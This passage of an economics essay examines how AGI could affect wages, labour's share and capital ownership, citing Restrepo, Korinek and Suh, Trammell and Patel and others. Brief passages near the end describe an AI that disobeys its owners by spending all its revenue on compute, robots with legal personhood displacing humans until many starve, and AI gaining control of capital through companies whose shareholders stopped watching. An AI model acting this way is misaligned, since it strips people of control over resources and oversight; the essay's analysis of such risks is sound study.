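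Even an exact figure for the brain's computation would not help much, because α depends on how much computation a machine needs for a task, and a brain may need far more or far less. Korinek and Suh (2024) give the example of arithmetic in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. A sum takes a computer one operation but probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. Vision feels effortless to people but requires a great deal of computation. Replacing a bookkeeper could therefore take much less computation than replacing a cleaner, though their brains are much alike.

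Better algorithms also reduce α without adding chips. Thompson and colleagues report that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. A chip's rated speed is also an imperfect guide to its real performance, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

An employer choosing between a person and AI compares the wage with the rent for compute, which depends on how much other users would pay for it. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year, amid tight supply. For a job that AI could already do, with compute as the main cost, that increase would have raised the most an employer would pay a person by about 30 per cent, even if workers had become no better at the job.

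### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists think people will always have something to trade, however good machines become. They rely on the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in the nineteenth century to explain why a country gains from trade even with a partner that is better at making everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or translate 100 letters, while a person can write one report or translate four letters. The AI system is faster at both tasks. But in the time it takes to translate a letter, it could write a whole report, while the person could write only a quarter of one. If letters trade for reports one for one, a person who translates for an hour can exchange her four letters for four reports, instead of writing just one herself. It seems to follow that machines should write the reports and people should translate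 the letters.

Restrepo replies that this last step misreads Ricardo. Even in Ricardo's example, with two countries and two goods, the principle implies only that at least one country specialises. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price. AGI would be like a very large country, because compute keeps growing while the number of people does not. If machines only wrote reports, the number of reports would keep growing but the supply of translations would not. That would be inefficient if translation is a bottleneck, so machines would have to translate as well.

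People could still translate alongside the machines, and would still earn more than by writing reports. In the example, a person would produce four translations an hour and a machine 100, so the worker would earn 4 per cent of what the machine rents for. A shortage of translators could push their pay up without limit before machines could translate, but no higher than that 4 per cent afterwards.

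Comparative advantage therefore guarantees a positive wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. If the machine rents for £200 an hour, the translator earns £8. If the rent falls to £20, she earns 80p, although her comparative advantage is unchanged. A subsistence wage, the least that will keep a worker alive, depends on the price of food and shelter, which Ricardo's calculation leaves out. After tractors arrived, a plough horse could still pull a cart, but a farmer would keep it for work only if the cart earned more than the horse's oats cost.

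Restrepo's equation gives a positive wage because it assumes, for simplicity, that human work adds to machine work and that employing a person costs nothing but the wage. In a warehouse full of robots, people might need wide aisles, lighting, insurance and somebody to check their work. If these cost more than the compute the people saved, a firm would not employ them even at a wage of zero.

Ricardo's countries could also refuse to trade and instead live off their own land. A worker who owns no land doesn't have that alternative, so even if she does better by trading than by working alone, she may still earn very little.

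### Total wages and the labour share

A wage that people can live on does not require a constant share of income, and wages can even rise for ever as the share goes to zero. Restrepo shows how in a second version of his model, where AI also does scientific research and each unit of compute becomes more productive as knowledge grows. The ceiling on wages rises with it. In that version

growth of technology = g / β and growth of output = g × (1 + 1/β),

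where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grew by 20 per cent a year and β were 2, wages would eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year and output by 30. People would be getting richer at a rate that no country has sustained, and their work would still be a vanishing part of the economy. This is why Restrepo can think that average wages will be higher and also that, as his title puts it, nobody would miss the workers.

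Restrepo also proves that AGI cannot push total wages below their level in an economy without compute. If a representative 1 per cent of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced things as people did before, the zone's output would equal 1 per cent of the old economy's total wages. The rest of the economy would lose what these workers now add to it, which under competition equals their current wages. If those wages were lower than before, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already arranges production so that no such move can increase output, so the workers must earn at least as much as before.

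If people could live on the old wages, on average they could live on the new ones. The result covers only total wages, though, so some workers could lose everything they earned while others gained more than that.

It also starts from an economy with no compute at all, the first row of the deliveries table. People today are closer to the second row. The 100 loaders lose nine-tenths of their pay when machines learn to load, yet Restrepo's result holds because they still earn as much as their predecessors did before any compute existed. Thompson and colleagues make this objection in general terms, saying it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, which found that wages have historically fallen when automation mostly took over workers' most expert tasks. They also question whether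 workers would still receive the value of what they add if the owners of AI companies became rich enough to dominate politics.

### When land is scarce too

Restrepo's guarantee holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need fields, buildings and energy, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

A simple illustration shows how much this can matter. Suppose that output is

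Y = E^0.8 × T^0.2,

where T is a fixed amount of land and E is effective labour, which counts human and machine work together. If machines increase E 1,000-fold, output rises about 250-fold. Each unit of labour now has a thousandth as much land to work with, though, and the wage, which is 0.8 × (T/E)^0.2, falls to about a quarter of its old level. The rent on an acre rises about 250-fold. An hour's pay therefore buys a quarter as many goods as before and a thousandth as much land. Anyone who used to earn less than about four times subsistence is now below it.

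These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the fall depends on how much land matters. If the exponents were 0.95 and 0.05, the wage would fall only to about 70 per cent. If better technology made everything four times as productive, wages would buy as many goods as at the start, but still only a thousandth as much land, because rents would also rise fourfold.

Restrepo gives two reasons to expect less harm than this. AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and wages and rents combined would still rise. In the illustration, that total rises about fiftyfold, but almost all of it is rent, so whether people gained or lost would depend on whether they owned land.

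Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier conclusion when they add a fixed input, such as minerals, to their model. They assume that this input receives 10 per cent of income and that automation takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never automates them all. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years human labour is no longer scarcer than capital. Under the same assumptions without the fixed input, wages rise for ever. Wages can therefore fall even if there are always jobs that only people can do, because something else that production needs may run short.

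Thompson and colleagues, who mention rare earth minerals, likewise think Restrepo goes too far in assuming that doubling compute and labour would always double output. They add that his formula measures what people get out of consumption as well as what firms produce, and that demand does not simply scale with income. As people get richer, they spend more of their money on things like healthcare, education and entertainment. They have enough of some goods and compete for others, such as the best house in the street, which only one family can have. Growing demand for education might raise teachers' pay, whereas competition for houses would have much the same effect as the shortage of land.

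### Wages that rise before they collapse

Korinek and Suh use a model to explain why rising wages today would not rule out a collapse later. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they would measure by the compute a machine needs. Machines can do every task below a frontier that moves up the ranking. The tasks complement one another, so output suffers if any is in short supply.

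Automating a task then affects wages in two ways. Output grows because plentiful capital replaces scarce labour, and this makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the workers who used to do the task crowd into the ones that are left, which pushes wages down. When capital is plentiful and few tasks are automated, the first effect is larger. Labour stops being scarcer than capital when the automated fraction of tasks reaches

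K / (K + L),

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour.

With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens at about 91 per cent. In one example with that ratio, where tasks are especially hard to substitute for one another, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. Wages start to fall at around 83 per cent automation, and drop by about 85 per cent. A forecast that extrapolated the wage trend at 75 per cent automation would have missed this fall.

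Wages also depend on how fast people save and invest, because new capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race between automation and investment:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
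| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a short time, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years until AGI in the simulations are assumptions based on a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, not estimates. In the model, wages can collapse years before machines can do everything, but they need not stay low if enough tasks remain hard to automate. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, adds that wages may fall even if full automation never comes, provided automation moves fast enough.

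"Collapse" here means that an hour of work earns only as much as the equivalent amount of capital, which is still above zero. Output meanwhile grows by 18 per cent a year in the baseline AGI scenario. The model has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so nobody in it goes hungry. A real worker with no savings would have only the collapsed wage.

In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh drop the assumption that all workers are alike. Each worker can do tasks up to a certain level of complexity, and their pay falls to the return on capital once machines pass that level. If there is no highest level of skill, a shrinking minority of workers may earn more and more while nearly everyone else loses. Workers who have invested most in their skills stand to lose the most when machines overtake them.

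They also calculate the effects of a government slowing automation to maximise wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would let automation run freely for 14 years and then slow it, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first, but would eventually grow to almost everything the country could have produced. At that point the country could in principle pay workers far more by automating everything and sharing the proceeds, so the case for slowing automation depends on doubting that anyone would share them.

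### Gradual and abrupt transitions

How painful the change would be depends partly on whether hardware or know-how is scarce. In what Restrepo calls a compute-binding transition, researchers know how to automate a job before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Suppose a paralegal searches case files, drafts contracts and interviews witnesses. As machines take over the searching, her pay dips for a while and she gradually spends more time on the other two tasks. Her pay recovers as the rest of the economy grows and makes those tasks more valuable. Machines start interviewing witnesses only when her pay has risen to what it would cost to use them, so it doesn't drop suddenly. Total wages rise throughout if all work is a bottleneck and more compute in some areas makes labour more valuable in others.

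In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as somebody discovers how. Employment in that task drops at once. The paralegal's pay may jump up or down, depending on how much the new method raises productivity. When firms automate the last of her three tasks, her pay must fall, because she has no other task to move to and loses the premium she earned while only people could do that one. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks firms cannot yet automate may earn very high wages for a time. The loaders in the deliveries example go through this kind of transition.

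Korinek and Suh find that even a shortage of compute may not protect wages during the transition. They consider a sudden advance that makes it possible to automate a whole group of tasks before anyone has built the chips to do them, and suggest that the rise of large language models may be such a case. At first people go on doing the tasks. As firms install chips, wages fall until machines have taken over the whole group, and then rise again. Wages fall because chips multiply while the stock of older machinery and buildings stays fixed for a time, like the land in the earlier illustration.

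The real transition would probably mix the two kinds, as Restrepo expects and as Thompson and colleagues do too. This year's increase in chip rents suggests that compute is now scarce for at least some uses. Thompson and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that, for tasks computer vision systems could already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Halving a cost every year for ten years reduces it about a thousandfold, so some of these tasks must have been extremely expensive to automate.

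Thompson and colleagues criticise Restrepo for assuming that compute keeps growing, even though somebody has to pay for it. Annual improvements in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018, as manufacturers approached the limits set by the size of atoms. AI chips have done better, and Epoch AI estimates that their cost-effectiveness improves by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take more than four years for a fixed budget to buy three times as much compute, so last year's tripling depended heavily on higher spending. If the cost of automating the remaining tasks fell too slowly, they argue, investors might stop adding compute while people still did much of the work. The labour share would then stop falling before it reached zero, because Restrepo's result requires compute to grow without limit.

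## What could keep people in demand as workers

Expensive compute would keep people in work only until it became cheaper. Demand for people could last longer if machines stay bad at some essential part of the work, if buyers want a person to do it, or if the law requires one.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

In many jobs, doing most of the work well is not enough. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call the tasks that limit the whole product "weak links".

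Take a surveyor who spends ten hours on each report, nine of them on calculations and drafting and one on inspecting the building. In a 40-hour week she completes four reports. If software did the nine hours of desk work instantly and for nothing, she could complete 40. Better software would not get her to 41, because each building still needs an hour of her time. In general, output per worker can rise at most

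1 / (1 − a)

times, where a is the share of working time that machines take over. At 80 per cent the limit is fivefold, at 90 per cent tenfold and at 99 per cent a hundredfold.

This would not save every surveyor's job. If 100 surveyors used to write 400 reports a week, and lower prices raised demand to 2,000, 50 surveyors writing 40 each would be enough. Those 50 might earn a great deal, though, since nobody could finish a report without them.

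Now suppose drones can inspect buildings just as well for £15 each. The limit of 40 reports disappears, and output depends on how many drones and computers firms buy. As with Restrepo's bookkeeper, the machine's cost caps a person's pay, here at £15 an inspection. Surveyors' pay could therefore rise while machines take over the first 90 per cent of the job, then collapse when they take over the rest.

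The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the American economy. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all the others stayed the same. Total output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where s is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They use a σ of 0.3, which means not very easily. Work that somebody could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of national income, and infinite productivity at all of it would raise output by less than a fifth. The answer depends heavily on σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

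The calculation also assumes the former office workers stay idle. If they all moved to work that still needed people, and did it as well as the people already doing it, the same model would give a gain of nearly half.

The long-run results depend on whether there are tasks that machines can never do. If 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated, workers' share of income eventually approaches 100 per cent, because the output of the other tasks becomes so plentiful. If machines can do every task, the share falls to zero and growth explodes. Yet when Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years. Slow growth in the coming decades would therefore not show that people will always be needed as workers.

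They also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate, and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The historical evidence behind these simulations is weaker than their logic. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They mark the paper as preliminary.

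Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between AI executives and economists to weak links, the hard-to-automate tasks that economists see as a serious constraint on growth. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than the Stanford model allows. Both sides can agree that such tasks limit growth and still disagree about how soon machines will do them. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. However, a machine might come to make that decision too.

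Partial automation can raise the value of human work even when the machine is no better than the person. In Gans and Goldfarb's model (*O-Ring Automation*, 2026), the quality of the output is the product of the qualities of the tasks, and workers spend the time they save on the tasks they still do. Suppose a cook divides her day between sauce and meat and achieves a quality of 0.6 on each, so the dish scores 0.36. If a machine takes over the sauce, also at 0.6, and the extra time lets her raise the meat to 0.9, the dish scores 0.54. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that indices that simply add up the tasks AI could do will overstate how many people it displaces.

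A bottleneck keeps workers in demand only if it consists of human work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that bottlenecks help determine how much AI can speed up research in fields such as cancer treatment. If the bottleneck is the time a tumour takes to respond to a drug, it will slow research without creating jobs. Slow automation doesn't guarantee good pay either. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy heading for full automation in which people's share of tasks shrinks slowly, but wages stagnate in the long run while output grows explosively.

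### Buyers who want a person

Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some kinds of work for several more decades, such as rewiring renovated buildings and playing professional sport. A good enough robot would put the electricians out of work, but spectators would still want human footballers. Some patients may also want a human carer, and some worshippers a human priest, however well a machine performs.

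Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he defined it as goods and services whose value comes partly from the fact that a human took part. He argues in *What will be scarce?* that AI could make this sector grow, because as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people become richer and spend more of their money on things that machines, by definition, cannot supply. Something similar happened with food. The share of American workers who farm fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to under 2 per cent now, although people eat more than before. Imas cites research attributing over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. He also points to Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and began hiring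 more baristas.

Experiments clearly show that people say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which participants liked the same paintings less and rated them less beautiful and profound when the label attributed them to AI. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human.

The evidence that people prefer human work is weaker when they have to pay for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 participants the opening of a short story, labelled as written by either a human or an AI, and measured how much money and effort they would spend to read the rest. Participants rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI, but they were willing to spend just as much money and effort on it. This was true even of the 36 per cent who said they valued human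 writing more. Afterwards, almost 40 per cent of participants said they would have paid less for a story by an AI than for one by a human.

People may pay extra for human work only when they can compare it with AI work. Research described by Columbia Business School found that participants valued human-made art more when it appeared beside AI art, but not when nobody mentioned AI. Artists might therefore gain from a market full of AI art, provided buyers can tell it from human work.

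Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and found that being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. Bidders apparently felt that an AI image could always be reproduced. These figures measure what people pay for exclusivity, but not how much more they would pay for an ordinary human-made print than for an AI-generated one. On personal care, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the preference stated in its title. That choice is better evidence of a wish for human company than a rating would be, but it does not show what people would pay.

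Whether such demand could employ most people depends partly on how many customers each worker serves. Suppose every adult wants to work 30 hours a week in a service that customers have to attend. If the service is one to one, like therapy, every adult must also receive 30 hours of it a week. If each worker serves ten people at once, as a teacher or tour guide might, every adult would have to attend for 300 hours, and a week has only 168. Demand for singers would support even fewer jobs if each had a million listeners. Handmade goods don't have this limit, because a tailor can spend 60 hours on a coat without taking up any of the buyer's time. Mass employment of this kind would therefore require people to spend heavily on individual attention and on things that take a long time to make by hand.

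Imas observes that teaching, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of these jobs exist because no machine can yet lift a patient safely or clean a hotel room, so the figure overstates how many jobs depend on customers preferring a human.

The economist Philip Trammell, commenting on Imas's essay, doubts that people will return to human services as they get richer. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, he writes, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. He thinks this is mostly because inventors keep creating new things to buy, which he expects AI to speed up. Imas makes a narrower claim, accepting that the labour share may fall but expecting human services to remain a substantial part of rich economies.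 He thinks the outlook may be worse for poorer countries that depend on making goods for rich ones.

Trammell's history casts serious doubt on any forecast that people will spend most of their future wealth on one another. It casts less doubt on the forecast that some human jobs will survive, because even a tiny share of an enormous economy could pay many people well.

### Jobs that the law reserves for people

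A law can keep people employed even where machines do the work better and customers do not care who does it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A bank might try to comply by having a clerk sign whatever its software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

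A law that requires people to make decisions would keep more of them employed than a law that only requires them to sign decisions made by AI. To decide a case herself, an official needs enough information and time to form her own view, and the authority to act on it. For example, a benefits officer who takes 20 minutes to judge a claim can decide 24 in an eight-hour day. If her office sends her 240 decisions drafted by AI, she has two minutes for each. The office would need ten officers to decide that many claims in a day, but only one to sign them.

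An officer may seldom overrule the software because it is seldom wrong or because she no longer reads the files, and it can be hard to tell which from the records. A regulator could find out by secretly adding some wrong decisions to the ones she reviews and counting how many she stops.

Governments may also want a person to be accountable for a decision, since imprisoning a program would serve no purpose. But accountability by itself would preserve few jobs, because one director could answer for millions of decisions, and companies already pay damages for faulty products that no employee inspected.

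### When including people becomes too costly

Duvenaud accepts that people could in principle always find some profitable trade with machines, but he told 80,000 Hours that in practice employing people may be more trouble than it is worth. He pointed out that firms do not want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour, and that the law forbids it. He expects adults to become similarly unreliable and worrying to involve in anything important, so that letting a human surgeon operate would seem like bringing a child to work and handing over the scalpel. Wiblin added that firms will redesign factories and offices around AI, and that people working there will then slow the machines down and make mistakes that the machines have to correct.

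*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI could take over steps of a job that people still do better. In their model, a worker who gives AI several consecutive steps checks only the final result. For example, a data scientist might have AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, which she then reads. If she did the analysis herself, she would have to check the data before she started and the AI's draft afterwards. If her doing the analysis saves the equivalent of ten minutes but the extra check takes 15, it is more efficient to leave the analysis to the AI, even though she is better at it.

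Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on how people use AI at work. AI is more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also does the neighbouring steps, and it does less in jobs where the steps that suit it are scattered. For example, they expect lecturers to hand more of their work to AI than tutors, because a lecturer prepares in one block while a tutor keeps stopping to respond to the student. A language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so mistakes in that order could distort the results.

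Requiring a person's signature protects workers less as AI becomes more reliable, because a firm can have AI do more of the steps before the person signs. The signer then does a smaller share of the work and has more to check.

Keeping people involved in the work would do the most economic harm where customers can go elsewhere. If AI designs a chip in an hour but the law requires a day of human review, customers will order from a country without that law. Family courts don't face this competition, and parents in a custody case may not mind waiting a day for a human judge.

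Duvenaud's example of 12-year-olds is also partly evidence against his view. Factories once employed many children because it was profitable, and governments stopped them. So laws can hold against competitive pressure for a long time if voters care enough. It is less certain that voters would support laws to keep human surgeons, especially if human surgeons killed more patients than AI did.

### Which kinds of relevance survive

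People stay in demand while they do "weak link" tasks, which machines can't yet do and without which output would fall. Workers who can stop production by acting together also have influence, and good wages help ensure that the economy serves them. Such work doesn't necessarily bring esteem; someone who buys a house, for example, may never learn who inspected the roof.

Customers' preference for human carers or artists protects esteem most directly. It also keeps people needed, but only by the customers who want them. Power stations and farms, for example, would run just as well without potters. A job may also become less satisfying before it disappears. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) argues that publicly demonstrating a machine can reduce the value of human work while people are still doing it.

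Laws that reserve jobs for people give a judge some influence over her cases if she actually decides them. An official who only approves a machine's decisions has almost no influence, though she still gets a salary, which may serve her well enough. Neither is needed if a machine could do the work equally well, and keeping a human judge may leave defendants worse off if the machine would judge more fairly. People's moral standing does not depend on their influence, their pay or whether they are needed.

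## Whether owning and spending can replace working

People who no longer earn wages might still matter to the economy as customers. Some people therefore think a fully automated economy makes no sense, because if nobody had a job, nobody could buy what the machines made, and the factories would close.

Factories need customers with money, but the money need not come from wages. Pensioners, for example, can buy bread with dividends. If machines did all the work, the income that now goes to workers would go to the machines' owners, who could spend it on yachts or on more machines. Governments could tax it and buy hospitals or missiles. If firms dismissed workers faster than owners found things to buy, demand might collapse for a while and cause a recession, but economies recover from recessions.

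Buyers don't have to want what most people want. The journalist Leighton Woodhouse points out in *The Slow Way* that the market will supply whatever somebody will pay for, whether Mother's Day cards or grenade launchers. He expects AI systems to become the biggest buyers once they do most of the producing, and to buy chips, data centres and robot factories. A chip factory, unlike a bakery, may not need human customers, and the bakery's owner can sell the business and buy shares in the chip factory.

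Much of this production would still ultimately serve people. A company that mines copper for robots may pay a dividend to a shareholder who spends it on a holiday, and a general who orders drones wants to win a war. Production would stop serving people only if no human ever collected the proceeds or cared about the result. That could happen if a dead founder's will required a company to reinvest its profits forever, or if the law let AI systems own property and they used it for themselves.

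*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story of the second kind. Robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the world's main producers and consumers, and stock markets rise and fall with industries where robots serve robots. The story shows how human customers could stop mattering without anyone intending it, but it depends on governments first giving robots legal rights.

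Woodhouse thinks people could lose control of the money even without such a law. An AI told to read X-rays might decide it could do this best by spending all its revenue on compute, leaving nothing for its owners' rent and food. That AI would be disobeying its owners. If AIs obeyed, people could all stop working and still decide what the economy made.

### Living like retirees

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that humanity could retire. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he considers what someone would look for in a country to retire to. She would want friends, low prices and little crime, but would not much care whether employers there valued her skills or how the locals answered surveys about their values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, what matters is that they obey the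 law well enough to respect human property. People's "retirement income" should then buy them a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich universe.

Hanson has worked this out in most detail for "ems", computer emulations of human brains that could do any human job. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that all humans would quickly have to retire, but that collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. The ems would be poor, because they could multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. They would crowd into a few cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. Hanson thinks the em era might be over in a year or two, and says he does not know what would follow.

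Retired people could get richer and still lose nearly all their economic weight. If a retired household's income rose tenfold while the economy grew a thousandfold, its share of the economy would fall to a hundredth of what it was.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the whole economy | £3 trillion | £3,000 trillion |
| Income of the household | £40,000 | £400,000 |
| Household's share | 1 part in 75 million | 1 part in 7.5 billion |

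The household can buy ten times as much of anything whose price has not changed, but its share of the economy is 1 per cent of what it was. If the same happened to every household, households' share of all spending would fall from, say, 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent. A boycott by every person in the country, which would once have ruined most firms, would then reduce their sales by less than 1 per cent.

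### Who would own the machines

Hanson's word "collectively" leaves out how unequally people own things. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he acknowledges that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorest half own 1 per cent.

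About half the wealth of poorer Americans is in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, think this is almost the worst thing to own in an automated economy. A cheap house doesn't help produce robots or energy, and much of its value comes from being near other people, which would matter less if nobody commuted. The land itself is worth little, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The fastest growth may also come from firms that small investors cannot buy into. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

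Even if everybody started with shares, differences in saving would make some people far richer than others. Suppose two households own the same amount and both earn 20 per cent a year. One spends half of its return and the other spends almost nothing. After 40 years the first is 45 times richer than it was and the second about 1,470 times richer, so the first has about 3 per cent as much as the second. Today workers can catch up by earning and saving. Trammell and Patel think full automation would end this. They think it would also stop poor countries from catching up with rich ones, because poor countries mainly have underused labour to offer.

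People who own a great deal today might also fail to own what matters later. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but the new wealth came from factories, canals and railways. They could not have bought a small piece of everything, because much of the growth was in firms that did not yet exist, and many founders needed only a small loan and then reinvested their profits. Duvenaud gave Wiblin the same example and added that, as far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

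The analogy to aristocrats is weaker if people own the AI systems that do the investing. One commenter on the LessWrong essay replied that it would be as if the aristocrats had employed some of the industrialists and workers to do nothing but make them richer. The aristocrats would then have known about the new factories as soon as anyone did. This helps people who can afford good AI advisers, but not those with no savings to invest.

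### How easily capital replaces labour

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital its returns fell and wages rose. In a full economy the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between capital and labour:

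capital income / labour income = c × (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ),

where K is capital, L labour and c a constant. Suppose capital now receives a third of all income, and the amount of capital per worker rises a hundredfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 0.5 per cent. If σ is 2, it rises to 83 per cent. At exactly 1 it does not change.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They expect this to change once robots can operate other machines, because extra capital could then be used without extra workers. Labour's share of income would then go to zero, and they conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They have since clarified that people might still work, and even earn very high wages, in such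 an economy.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labour, but argues that this shows only that capital's share of income will rise. That share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent. For it to approach 100 per cent while people still earn wages, capital must grow faster than wages forever, so the return on one more machine must always cover both its loss of value and the return savers demand for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine must return 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that.

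His point about land is stronger than his point about obsolescence. A chip loses value partly because the same money now buys a better one, so total computing power can keep growing even as old chips become worthless. The dispute matters more to workers than to owners. If labour kept a fifth of an enormous economy, most people could live well on wages without owning shares. If labour's share fell to almost nothing, wages might still be high, as Trammell and Patel say, but their argument does not guarantee it.

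Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One such assumption here is that humans will remain the owners. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, expects AI systems to end up owning almost all capital because they will understand new investments better than people do. If the law does not let AI systems own anything, they would first have to control companies whose human shareholders had stopped paying attention.

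### Competition for land and energy

People might keep their shares and see their incomes grow, but Duvenaud told Wiblin that the good years he expects at first would end once the machine economy had doubled so many times that land, power or some other basic resource became scarce again. As machines learned to produce more on each square kilometre, setting land aside for people and their food would cost more. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, solar panels become more profitable than farms, and most of the remaining humans starve.

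As in the earlier example with a fixed amount of land, much would depend on who owned it. If a solar company would pay £1 million a year for the acre a family lives on, a family that rents would have to match the offer or leave, while a family that owns the acre could stay or lease it to the company and live on the rent. Owners would be at risk only if they had to sell or if their property tax rose with the land's price.

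The shortage may also be a long way off. Trammell and Patel estimate that the owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income, and they see few signs of that share rising. They think it would eventually approach 100 per cent if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. How long that takes depends on how fast the economy grows. Output would take over two centuries to grow a thousandfold at 3 per cent a year, but ten years if it doubled every year.

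### Whether owners would keep their property

A title to land or shares protects its owner only if courts and police enforce it. Duvenaud compares such owners to a useless head of state and doubts that those running the machine economy would keep respecting their rights. He points out that kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet ended up as figureheads with a very small part of the surplus.

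Hanson replies that people respect property for reasons other than kindness. After speaking to a group of retired people, he wrote in *Retiring Humans* that many of them thought only empathy stopped younger people from killing them and taking their things. He thinks they overlook the economic reasons. For example, if a court let anybody rob the old, every other contract would be less safe. If robots used the same law to settle disputes among themselves as with humans, they could not easily abolish it for humans alone. But young people have a further reason to protect the old, because they expect to grow old themselves, and robots would have no such reason to protect humans.

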